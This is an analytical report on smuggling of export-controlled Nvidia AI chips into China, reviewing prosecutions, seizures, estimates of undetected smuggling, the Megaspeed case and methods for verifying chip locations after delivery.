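Greg Lui owns EarthMade Computer, a reseller near Los Angeles. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced his arrest on October 1, 2026. The indictment alleges that in 2023 and 2024 Lui sent servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore, with false documents about who would use them. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, gives more detail. EarthMade allegedly received over $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in the first ten months of 2024. One order of 27 servers cost about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each, which is about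 the price of an eight-chip machine. The servers went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, and a co-conspirator later told a Malaysian official that they had gone on to a buyer in China.

In a much smaller Florida case, the government announced in November 2025 that it had arrested four men over chips that traveled through Malaysia and Thailand (Fortune, 2025). Prosecutors say the group used a fake real-estate firm in Tampa as the buyer and got 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two further attempts, one involving ten H100 supercomputers and the other 50 H200 chips, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026).

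### Singapore, Taiwan and Malaysia

In early 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who the end users would be. Fortune values the case at around $390 million. Because the charge is fraud rather than illegal export, the men could be convicted without the public learning anything more about Chinese clusters.

On August 24, 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager and two people from Super Micro, in connection with 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 74 of the servers reached China and 56 never left Taiwan. Of the 74, 50 went through Indonesia, 16 directly, and 8 through Japan and then Hong Kong. An economist comparing the trade records of any one pair of countries would have missed some of these servers,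 even if the records were perfect. Prosecutors describe the Nvidia manager as the key figure in releasing the chips. Nvidia says it will work with the authorities to resolve the allegations.

Malaysia has seized servers in transit. On June 5, 2026, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport found 72 servers in the free trade zone, and on October 15 they found 30 more. The June servers were worth 52.9 million ringgit, or roughly $179,000 each, according to The Straits Times. The October servers were worth about $12.2 million, or some $407,000 each, so the June machines were probably older or held fewer chips. Officials suspect that one syndicate was behind both shipments and three other attempts, Fortune reports. Both times, officials said the servers were bound for another Asian country but declined to name it.

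The officers could act because of Malaysia's July 2025 permit rule. Earlier that year the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country, but the rule covers only chips leaving it, including those in transit through a free zone. It gives customs officers a reason to open crates at the airport and a charge to bring when the permit is missing.

In November 2026, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was working closely with Singapore and the United States against chip smuggling. That cooperation seems to have been at an early stage. A day earlier, Singapore had complained of "limited information or assistance" from American counterparts in a 2025 investigation of several companies. Teoh reports that Malaysia's prime minister said neither country had made a formal request. A smuggled server can leave evidence in all three countries, and in late 2026 it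 was far from clear that anyone had combined it.

### Where the trails end

The table shows how much the public evidence establishes in each case. The lag is the time from the shipment, or from the seizure in Malaysia's cases, to the first official disclosure.

| Case | Legal stage | Quantity | Dates and route | Last holder named | End user or site named | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw denies the charges; Chang has not appeared | $2.5 billion sold to Company-1; at least $510 million diverted in spring 2025 | 2024–2025; US, Taiwan, Southeast Asia, China | "Company-1"; OBON in press reports | Alibaba in press reports, which it denies; no site | 10 months for the spring 2025 shipments |
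| Gatekeeper | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty; charges against two others | At least $160 million, including attempts | October 2024–May 2025; US to China and Hong Kong, at least once through Singapore | Hao Global, Texas | Neither | 7–14 months |
| Florida | Charges, November 2025 | 400 A100s | October 2024–January 2025; US, Malaysia and Thailand, China | A front company in Tampa | Neither | 10–13 months |
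| Lui | Charges, September 2026 | Over $300 million | 2023–2024; US, Malaysia and Singapore, China | EarthMade, California | "The Chinese government", according to the FBI; no site | About 2–3 years |
| Singapore | Charges, early 2025 | About $390 million | Through Singapore; dates unclear | Buyers in Singapore | Neither | Unclear |
| Taiwan | Charges, August 2026 | 74 B300 servers delivered, 56 stopped | Taiwan to China, directly or through Indonesia, Japan and Hong Kong | A company in Japan, for 8 servers | Neither | Probably a year at most |
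| Malaysia, June | Seizure; investigation open | 72 servers | June 5, 2026; Asia to Asia through Kuala Lumpur | An unnamed Malaysian firm | Neither | 21 days |
| Malaysia, October | Seizure; investigation open | 30 servers | October 15, 2026; Asia to Asia through Kuala Lumpur | An unnamed Malaysian firm | Neither | 13 days |

(Taiwan's lag is an inference: Nvidia only began shipping the B300 in the second half of 2025.)

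None of the eight cases identifies a data center or even a city in China. Most trace the chips only as far as the exporter or the first company abroad, whereas All Eyes on Wagner's customs declarations led to Suzhou and Chengdu. Those few cheap records are more useful for finding where the chips went, but the prosecutions are much better evidence that smuggling took place and of how much money it involved.

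Two cases point to a possible end user. Bloomberg's anonymous sources say that Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, was one of several final customers for Company-1's servers. Alibaba says it has no business relationship with OBON or Super Micro and has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centers. The sources' claim is hard to check from outside, and they did not say which of Alibaba's many data centers received the servers or how many each took. If the claim is right, an analyst would have fewer owners to investigate but still many buildings.

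In the Lui case, an FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold the technology to "the Chinese government" but did not name an agency. The buyer could have been a ministry, a military laboratory or a city's computing center. The official may also have been speaking loosely, because the charges concern exports to China, whoever the buyer was.

A public smuggling case can confirm that a cluster may contain smuggled chips, but it is very unlikely to be the first sign that the cluster exists. Malaysia disclosed its seizures within three weeks, but those servers never reached a cluster. Cases in which chips did arrive took from seven months to about three years to become public, except perhaps in Taiwan, and by then the buyer had usually had time to install, move or sell the servers.

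### What investigators hold

The US Department of Justice says the defendants in the Super Micro case used encrypted messages to discuss how many servers to order and where in China to send them. American investigators therefore appear to know the delivery locations for part of a $2.5 billion flow of servers, but the department's announcement doesn't list any.

A delivery location is the closest thing to a cluster's address in any of these cases, but it could be a warehouse or a freight forwarder's depot, especially if the buyer wanted to hide its identity. The messages also date from 2024 and 2025. An intelligence agency would want to check each location against more recent evidence, such as imagery or a power connection, before treating it as a cluster.

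Payment records may be more useful for finding the buyer, since somebody has to pay for the chips, while a freight forwarder can handle a crate without knowing who wants it. In the Gatekeeper case, the records behind the $50 million in transfers should name the companies and people who sent the money, though these may be intermediaries too. In the Lui case, American and Malaysian officials may know which Chinese buyer received the 27 servers, because a co-conspirator told a Malaysian official about the sale. The chips that agents seized in the United States carry factory identifiers, which could help investigators trace the first buyer and perhaps other chips from the same order.

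Investigators can also question cooperating witnesses, such as Sun, under oath about deliveries that no document records. That evidence could become public if Liaw's case goes to trial, but in a 2027 trial it would concern shipments made two or three years earlier.

It is unclear whether evidence from smuggling cases reaches the people who look for clusters. CSIS's 2024 paper *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* argues that American intelligence agencies did a lot to help enforce export controls during the Cold War, but that this capability has since withered. It calls for intelligence to be shared with the Commerce Department. Using smuggling cases to find data centers would also require the department to share its case files with intelligence agencies.

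### Who gets caught

Prosecutors mostly charge people they can hope to arrest, which is partly why the trails end where they do. The American defendants include business owners in Texas, New York and California, while any Chinese buyers mentioned are unnamed companies. A Chinese company that organized and paid for a shipment may matter more than the exporter who filled in the forms, but an American court is unlikely to get hold of its managers.

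Failed deals are also easier to detect than successful ones. In March 2026 the US government accused Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English of trying to buy servers for China through false buyers in Thailand. One order, in October 2023, was for 750 servers at $170 million. A company's compliance checks stopped it, and a second attempt, for 500 servers, also failed. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports that Nvidia said the would-be smugglers received no chips from it. The three presumably left more evidence than careful smugglers would, because they discussed their plans at length in a group chat. When Kelly drafted a sales pitch that mentioned China, Zheng allegedly told him to delete it because it would draw the government's attention.

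Large smuggling schemes are easier to notice than small ones, but they may still run for a long time before investigators catch them. Company-1 was at one point Super Micro's 11th most profitable customer, and its rapid growth prompted the October 2024 audit. Yet at least $510 million of servers were diverted half a year after that audit.

The cases are therefore unrepresentative of smuggling as a whole. They probably overstate the role of small American exporters and of people who put incriminating things in writing. They provide little evidence about chips transferred abroad between companies with no American staff or bank accounts. Malaysia's seizures are biased in a different way, because they depend on where officers open crates. Both took place in the free zone of one airport.

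Enforcement capacity limits the number of cases. In 2024, CSIS reported that the Bureau of Industry and Security had fewer than 600 employees and a budget just under $200 million to cover every controlled American technology and every restricted destination. AI chips were one of hundreds of controlled items. CSIS also cited reporting by The Information that found at least eight chip-smuggling networks, each with deals worth more than $100 million. A staff of that size could not have pursued them all quickly.

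Since then, Congress has given the bureau an extra $44 million, and the Trump administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027, which Gerut reports would double the workforce devoted to export controls. The bureau is also due to hire export control officers for Taiwan and Finland. More staff should lead to more cases, so a rise in prosecutions over the next few years won't necessarily mean that smuggling has increased.

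Money and staff also go to cases unrelated to AI clusters. In the year to May 2026, the bureau announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology sent to China. Most of that came from Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, and Cadence, which makes chip-design software. A large company with an American headquarters keeps records and can pay a fine, while a shell company like Hao Global has almost no assets to collect.

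More staff may shorten the delays, but probably not by much. David Rybicki, a lawyer who works on export enforcement, told Gerut that most investigations take years and that current ones may not lead to charges for several more. On that schedule, the public may not learn about some servers smuggled in 2026 until the end of the decade, when many of their chips will be obsolete.

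## Estimating how many smuggled chips go undetected

Prosecutors and journalists have found only part of the smuggling, so any national total has to include an estimate of what they missed. The best-known estimates for China draw on the same small set of indictments and news reports and differ mainly in how they extrapolate from it.

### Counting the sellers

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated how many AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 in their June 2025 working paper for CNAS, a Washington think tank. They multiplied the number of people selling restricted chips in China by the average number each sold. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal had reported about 70 sellers advertising online, 25 of whom it had verified. Some of the 70 might have had nothing to sell, and other sellers might never advertise, so Grunewald and Fist used a range of 38 to 150, roughly half to double the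 reported number. They assumed average sales of 17 to 1,000 chips per seller per month.

Multiplying the midpoints of the two ranges gives a rough version of their estimate. Because the ranges are so wide, the natural midpoint is the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two ends multiplied together. This gives about 75 sellers and 130 chips a month per seller, or just under 120,000 chips a year in total. Using the two low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips a year, and using the two high ends gives 1.8 million.

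Grunewald and Fist also considered a second route, in which smugglers run real cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia that each buy 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and send 40 to 99 percent of them to China. They put a 75 percent chance on the small sellers being the only major route, 20 percent on both routes operating, and 5 percent on their whole framework being wrong. Their median estimate was about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a 90 percent interval of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. The largest cases to surface since then, Super Micro and Megaspeed, look more like the second route, so 20 percent now seems too low.

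Sales per seller is the less certain of the two main inputs. The news reports suggested an average of about 200 chips a year, the bottom of the range. At that rate, seventy sellers would move 14,000 chips, a tenth of the median estimate. The other nine-tenths depend on a few very large dealers. Reporters documented single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, so such dealers exist, but nobody knows how many there are.

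As a check, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites and found 57 advertisements for servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers mentioned stock, it averaged 1,200 chips per server advertisement and 400 per card advertisement. Applying those averages to all the advertisements gives almost 100,000 chips. They call this data patchy and probably unreliable. Some advertisements may be fake, several dealers may advertise the same chips, and stock on one day doesn't measure a year's sales.

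### Epoch AI's two estimates

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) makes two estimates of how many chips are smuggled into China, one based on chips leaving the legal supply chain and the other on chips for sale inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree. Neither includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch AI's diversion estimate starts from a list of alleged cases in 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. These cases involve about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s (H100e). The alleged Super Micro case accounts for 141,000 H100e and the alleged Megaspeed case for 111,000, together almost nine-tenths of the total. Epoch AI then lowers the total to account for false or exaggerated allegations and raises it to account for undetected cases.

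The resale estimate follows the CNAS method, but uses a wider range for the number of sellers in 2025 because reporters published fewer counts that year. It also allows for bigger dealers during the H20 ban of April to July 2025, when one dealer sold almost $400 million of chips, according to the Financial Times. Epoch AI then raises the result to cover buyers who arrange their own smuggling without a reseller.

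| Estimate | Input | Median | 90% range, unless noted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Accuracy of the allegations | 80% | 61–94% |
| Diversion | Share of diverted chips detected | About 25% | 10–80% in the main text, 10–60% in a footnote |
| Resale | Sellers in 2024 | Not given | 38–150 |
| Resale | Sellers in 2025 | Not given | 20–200 |
| Resale | Chips per seller per year | Not given | 204–12,000 (95% range); higher during the H20 ban |
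| Resale | Share of chips sold through dealers | 82% | 57–96% |

The two ranges for the detection rate, 10 to 60 percent and 10 to 80 percent, can't both be right. The footnote gives the median more exactly, as 24.5 percent, which is the geometric mean of 10 and 60. The geometric mean of 10 and 80 is about 28 percent. The footnote therefore probably describes the model that Epoch AI ran.

Epoch AI combines the inputs using a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each input, favoring the more likely values in its range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The median is the middle result, and the 90 percent interval is the range containing the middle 90 percent of results.

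In each run, Epoch AI varies sellers' sales using a market-wide shock shared by all sellers plus individual variation. If all sellers had the same sales, the totals would swing too widely, and if their sales were independent, high and low values would cancel out and make the interval too narrow.

The diversion estimate has a median of about 530,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The resale estimate has a median of about 700,000 and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Blending the two, with more weight on diversion, gives an estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled through the end of 2025, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

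### The calculation by hand

The diversion estimate reduces to one line of arithmetic:

total = alleged cases × share of allegations that are accurate ÷ share of smuggling detected

With 282,000 H100e of alleged cases and 80 percent accuracy, about 226,000 H100e remain. The total then depends entirely on the detection rate.

| Detection rate | Total smuggled (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 million |
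| 24.5% | 920,000 |
| 60% | 376,000 |
| 80% | 282,000 |

(The last total matches the alleged cases only because 80 percent accuracy and 80 percent detection cancel out.)

Epoch AI's median estimate for diverted chips is 530,000, below 920,000, mainly because Epoch discounts the two largest cases. It assumes that $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro's servers reached China, since prosecutors allege that "most" of them did. For Megaspeed, it assumes anywhere from zero to 50,000 chips. Using the midpoints of both ranges reduces the alleged total from 282,000 to about 190,000 H100e, and the same formula then gives about 620,000. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the shapes of the distributions in the simulation.

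### Where the detection rate comes from

Nobody has measured how much chip smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI based its figure partly on estimates that authorities detect about 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud. It considers fraud a better comparison than drug smuggling because investigators who identify a repeat offender can go back through old orders instead of having to intercept each shipment.

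That is a reasonable argument for a rate above the one for drugs, but not for one as high as 25 percent. Tax authorities can audit a random sample of returns to learn what their ordinary checks miss, but nobody can inspect a random sample of Chinese server rooms. Tax evaders are also subject to the government that is looking for them, whereas the buyers of smuggled chips are in China, where selling the chips is legal.

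The detection rate probably varies with size as well. A uniform rate of 24.5 percent implies about three undetected cases of equal size for every case on the list. That is plausible for a dealer with 2,000 chips but less plausible for a $2.5 billion scheme, which has to pass through the books of a large server maker. If investigators catch 60 percent of smuggling on the scale of Super Micro and Megaspeed but only 10 percent of the rest, the total is about 450,000 H100e, using the discounted figures for the two large cases. Small smugglers account for more than half of that total.

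More recent reporting makes large hidden schemes more plausible. The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang* linked Alice Huang, an executive at Megaspeed, to at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chip shipments, three times the Super Micro figure. *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) relays a claim from two people who know Alice Huang that these shipments moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. It is unclear how much the shipments overlap with Megaspeed's own purchases. Most of the chips were H100s and H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion*, so they would equal roughly 240,000 H100e.

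The new case could raise either the estimated total or the detection rate, assuming the claim is true, all the shipments came before 2026, and none of them were already on Epoch AI's list. If the detection rate stays at 24.5 percent, the case adds about 780,000 H100e to the total, because the formula multiplies every new case by 3.3. But if the true total was 660,000 H100e all along, the detection rate has risen to about 63 percent. The published evidence isn't enough to tell which is closer to the truth.

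Removing a case has an equally large effect. Nvidia has since said that it located "substantially" all of Megaspeed's missing chips. If that is correct, the hand-calculated national estimate falls by more than a third, from 920,000 to about 560,000 H100e.

### How much the agreement is worth

ChinaTalk estimates that smugglers brought 452,000 H100e into China through 2025, which is comfortably inside Epoch AI's interval.

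| Period | CNAS (H100e) | ChinaTalk (H100e) | Epoch AI (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | Uses the CNAS chip count | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | No estimate | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| Through 2025 | No estimate | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

ChinaTalk's total is higher than 103,000 plus 312,000 because it counted each of the 140,000 chips in the CNAS median as one H100e, although about a third of the chips in the CNAS model were older and weaker, mostly A100s. Much of the remaining gap between ChinaTalk and Epoch AI comes from 2025. Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled that year were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and a B200, which is a Blackwell chip, counts as about 2.5 H100e.

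The agreement is weaker support than it looks because ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI modeled its resale estimate on the same paper. If the CNAS range for sales per seller were wrong, all three estimates would be wrong. ChinaTalk's 2025 figure was also unstable. News of the Super Micro charges alone raised its median from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

Epoch AI's diversion and resale estimates aren't fully independent. Five cases appear on both lists, totaling only about 9,000 H100e. There may also be a larger overlap. The Financial Times reported that dealers in China sold over $1 billion of restricted chips between April and July 2025, and those sales may have included some of the $510 million of Super Micro servers allegedly sent to China that spring. Epoch AI notes that smuggled hardware can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so those servers alone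 could have sold for $765 million to $1 billion. However, some of the dealers' stock came from Dell and Asus, and the size of the overlap is unknown.

Epoch AI averages the two estimates rather than adding them, so it doesn't count these chips twice. But averaging makes the interval too narrow, because errors in independent estimates tend to offset each other, while errors that both estimates share don't. Averaging also raises the median when both distributions have a long tail of high values, which is why a blend that favors the 530,000 estimate has a median of 660,000. If each run of the simulation instead picked one of the two estimates at random, the median would lie between 530,000 and 700,000, and the interval would run from about 200,000 to around 2 million.

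The research firm SemiAnalysis avoids the need for a detection rate by comparing the number of chips shipped with the number installed in data centers outside China. In December 2026, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. At 10 megawatts per 10,000 chips, that would be about 1.5 million H100s. This is near the top of Epoch AI's interval, although it covers most of an extra year. But chips in storage, or in a data center outside China that the firm has missed, can look like smuggled ones, and outsiders can't check the firm's private data.

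The public trade figures that SemiAnalysis cites are easier to assess. They show at least $11 billion of suspicious server trade in 2026, and the average prices for Malaysia and Indonesia, $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, are typical of AI servers. Some of this could be licensed H200 sales, but Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered the mainland under license, and servers containing that many would be worth about $2 billion. The other $9 billion would buy about 180,000 chips at $400,000 per eight-chip server.

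Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That isn't far off globally, since 660,000 H100e is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, but it is also roughly a third of the AI computing power in China.

### From a total to a place

None of these estimates places smuggled capacity in a particular building, city or province, and they are just as vague about timing. Epoch AI publishes quarterly figures, but it calculated those for 2024 by dividing the annual total in proportion to Nvidia's H100 production one quarter earlier. A rise in one of those quarters is therefore not evidence that a new cluster was being filled.

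If the 660,000 H100e were all H100s, they would draw roughly 660 megawatts. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that one of China's largest AI sites has up to 286 megawatts of IT power. The smuggled chips could fill two such sites, or they could be spread across about 2,600 server rooms with 250 chips each.

Evidence on sales inside China suggests that smuggled chips are scattered across many small sites. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. An order that size would need about a quarter of a megawatt, far too little to stand out in satellite images. The diversion cases suggest larger buyers, because two schemes account for most of the alleged chips, but a pass-through company can split a large consignment among many customers. ChinaTalk also doubts that all of the chips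 are usable in large clusters, since Nvidia won't service smuggled hardware. The two halves of Epoch AI's model can therefore give the same total but imply very different sets of buildings.

Epoch AI's interval is also wide compared with any single site. It spans 1.3 million H100e, about as much computing power as China had bought legally or made for itself by the end of 2025. An analyst could add or remove several of the country's largest clusters without contradicting the estimate.

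Journalists have located a few of the smuggled chips. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) describes a data center with a rack of 72 Blackwell-generation chips. The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that nearly 400 servers ended up at companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui. At eight chips each, those servers would hold about 3,200 chips, or 0.7 percent of the 466,000 that Epoch AI estimates had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

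## What happens to the trail after a chip is delivered

A customs declaration describes a server on the day it crosses a border. Suppose a Malaysian company imports a hundred AI servers in March, declares them correctly, and stores them because its data center isn't finished. In June it sells forty of them to another Malaysian company, which installs them in a different state. The forty servers stay in Malaysia, so nobody files a new declaration. An investigator who reads the March declaration a year later will learn the right importer, model and quantity, but will look for forty of the servers in the wrong place.

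Everything in this example can be lawful. If the second company later sends its servers to China, the March declaration remains accurate, and the first importer may not know about the shipment. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

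### Megaspeed

The largest known example is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia hardware, installs it in rented data center space and sells access to it. The company split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023, according to The New York Times' *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, and soon became Nvidia's biggest buyer in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg used Malaysian and Indonesian customs records to count Megaspeed's imports. Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* gives Bloomberg's total as at least 136,000 processors, worth $4.6 billion, through November 2025.

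The company looked small for purchases on this scale. New York Times reporters found two employees at its Singapore office on a weekday. A letter from Senator Tom Cotton's office says the few staff there and in Malaysia rarely saw the executives, most of whom were based in China.

Megaspeed's ownership is also in dispute. C4ADS traced the company to a web of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China, wording that does not identify any owner as Chinese. Nvidia said that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders and operated entirely outside China.

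Even the identity of Megaspeed's chief executive is unclear. Cotton's letter names James Tan, a Singaporean living in Shanghai. A joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) instead names Alice Huang, whom American agents interviewed in June 2025. Megaspeed says she left that August. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia's general counsel later told a White House official that Huang was "not as important" at Megaspeed as she had claimed.

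### The gap of 50,000 chips

Much of the suspicion about Megaspeed comes from a gap between chip counts, and published accounts differ on which counts to compare. Stanciuc relays Bloomberg's finding that Nvidia told American officials its hardware partners had sold Megaspeed 50,000 fewer chips than they actually had. Epoch AI says Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centers held tens of thousands fewer chips than the company had imported. If the 50,000 is subtracted from the 136,000 chips imported, about 86,000 remain.

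The 86,000 figure could be a count of sales or of chips that somebody saw. If it counts sales, the gap shows that Nvidia didn't know how much its own partners had sold, and every chip might still have been in Megaspeed's data centers. If inspectors counted 86,000 chips at the sites, another 50,000 were somewhere else at the time. They could have been in China, but also in a warehouse, in a data center that nobody visited, or with another company in the region that had bought them.

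Timing might explain part of the gap too. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025. If Bloomberg's import total includes those chips and Nvidia made its count earlier, they would account for about a third of the gap.

The gap therefore proves that at least one set of figures was incomplete. It also shows that neither Nvidia nor the US government had a full account of one very large customer's chips. Proving that any of those chips left Southeast Asia requires further evidence from China, such as the nearly 400 servers that reporters traced to companies linked to Alice Huang. Those servers would account for only about 6 percent of the gap, and they may not have come through Megaspeed.

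Nvidia's account has changed. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. In December it said it had found the missing hardware in additional warehouses, but it didn't give a number. Nvidia had also told Washington that it had visited eight data center operators, and two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on that, but has maintained that it found no evidence of diversion. Megaspeed says it follows all applicable rules, including US export controls, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news.

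### Megaspeed's own records

Reuters has since obtained internal documents that list 110 deals and other entries from 2024 and 2025. These total about $13.3 billion, but that includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, so it is much larger than Megaspeed's real spending. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the biggest entries.

Many of the hardware orders went to Aivres Systems, a California company with ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on a US blacklist. Four of these orders cover 6,516 servers with H100 or H200 chips, at about $244,000 per server, or about 52,000 chips if each server holds eight. A fifth, dated July 2025, is for 249 GB300 "computing modules" for a total of $804 million. At $3.2 million each, these must be whole racks, which normally hold 72 chips, so the order comes to roughly 17,900 chips.

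Reuters could not establish which of the deals went through, but customs records make it very likely that this one did. They show 17,544 GB300 chips, worth $787 million, arriving in Malaysia that November. The order and the customs records both put the price at just under $45,000 per chip, and their quantities differ by 2 percent. This close a match is much stronger evidence of a delivery than the contract or the customs entry alone.

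Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month before the order. Even after a chip designer stops selling to a customer, its chips can evidently still reach that customer through a server maker.

The documents also list customers, which customs records never do. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns, appears repeatedly. Two entries from March 2025 describe refundable deposits of $2.12 billion and $1.52 billion for 615 computing modules and 440 Blackwell systems, under an agreement that runs to March 2028. Such deals could be legal, because US rules let Chinese companies rent chips abroad until recently. A chip can therefore stay in Malaysia for its whole life and be used mainly by a Chinese company. It belongs in an estimate of the computing power Alibaba can use, but not in a count of clusters inside China.

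Megaspeed also had contracts for a lot of data center space, unlike OBON, the Bangkok company that press reports link to the Super Micro case. One Malaysian agreement covers 96 megawatts over seven years for $897 million. Three smaller leases total $241 million, enough for another 26 megawatts at the same price and length. The 136,000 chips would need at least 136 megawatts, and more if many are Blackwells. These leases could therefore have housed most of the chips if the halls were ready in time. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* reports that Bloomberg found gaps between Megaspeed's declared capacity and its imports.

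### The investigations

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales, and in June its agents inspected the company alongside Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the Commerce inquiry stopped suddenly. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the pause to the Justice Department, and both accounts may be true.

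On November 23, 2026, BIS filed a rule that puts Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies on its Entity List. Suppliers now need a license to send them anything covered by US export rules, and BIS will normally deny one. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any occurred. Alibaba disputes the listing and says Apex never broke US export rules, according to InternetUA's *Чипи Nvidia на $13,3 млрд для клієнтів із Китаю* (2026).

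The Jerusalem Post's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in probe* reported on December 2 that prosecutors have also sent Nvidia subpoenas but are treating it as a witness. Singapore's police have confirmed a separate investigation into suspected breaches of local law, according to MEXC's *Nvidia client Megaspeed investigated in Singapore for export violations*. EconoTimes found no reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of November 11, and later coverage of the subpoenas mentions none.

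### Checking chips after delivery

Governments and companies have several ways to check a chip's location after the sale, and the US Congress is considering whether to require one.

| Method | What it can report | Who receives the report | Reliability | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government end-use check | The equipment in one building on one day | BIS and usually the host government | Good on the day, then declines | In use, with few staff |
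| Vendor's site inspection | The same | The vendor, which may tell the government | Depends on access and on the vendor's sales records | In use |
| Tracker in a shipment | The position of a crate | US investigators | Good until somebody unpacks the crate | Reported in August 2025; current use unknown |
| Nvidia's location software | Roughly which country a chip is in | The operator and Nvidia | Rough, and only where the operator installs it | Optional for customers |
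| Ping-based check | The greatest possible distance from a known server | Undecided: BIS, chip designers or a third party | Better at confirming a location than at finding a missing chip | Proposed; not required by law |

Of these methods, only an inspection identifies a building and shows what is in it, but the result can still be hard to interpret. Cotton's letter describes a Malaysian data center where American officials found export-controlled chips still in their boxes. The location was plausible, but the chips weren't part of a working cluster, and the officials couldn't tell from the boxes whether the owner was waiting for electricity or for a buyer.

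Inspectors also have to confirm that the equipment is real, as the dummy servers in the Super Micro case showed. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that visits should be random or at very short notice, like nuclear inspections. BIS is already short of staff and would need more people to carry out such visits.

Vendors have more staff and know their own products, but they have a commercial interest in finding nothing wrong. Nvidia's inspections of Megaspeed would be more persuasive if Nvidia had published how many chips it saw at each stage and all eight operators had confirmed its account.

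The trackers hidden in some shipments work only until delivery, though investigators could use one to learn which warehouse received a crate. US authorities chose shipments they considered at high risk of diversion, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), so the results wouldn't show how often ordinary shipments are diverted.

### How a ping-based check works

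In a ping-based check, a server at a known location sends a chip a message and times the reply. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, so the server knows which chip replied. No signal travels faster than light, and light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. Since the message has to go both ways, the limit is:

greatest possible distance = 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

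If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometers away. It could be in Johor or Kuala Lumpur, but not in mainland China, which is about 2,000 kilometers away. A reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be in southern China, or it could be in Johor on a slow connection, because routers and indirect cables add delay.

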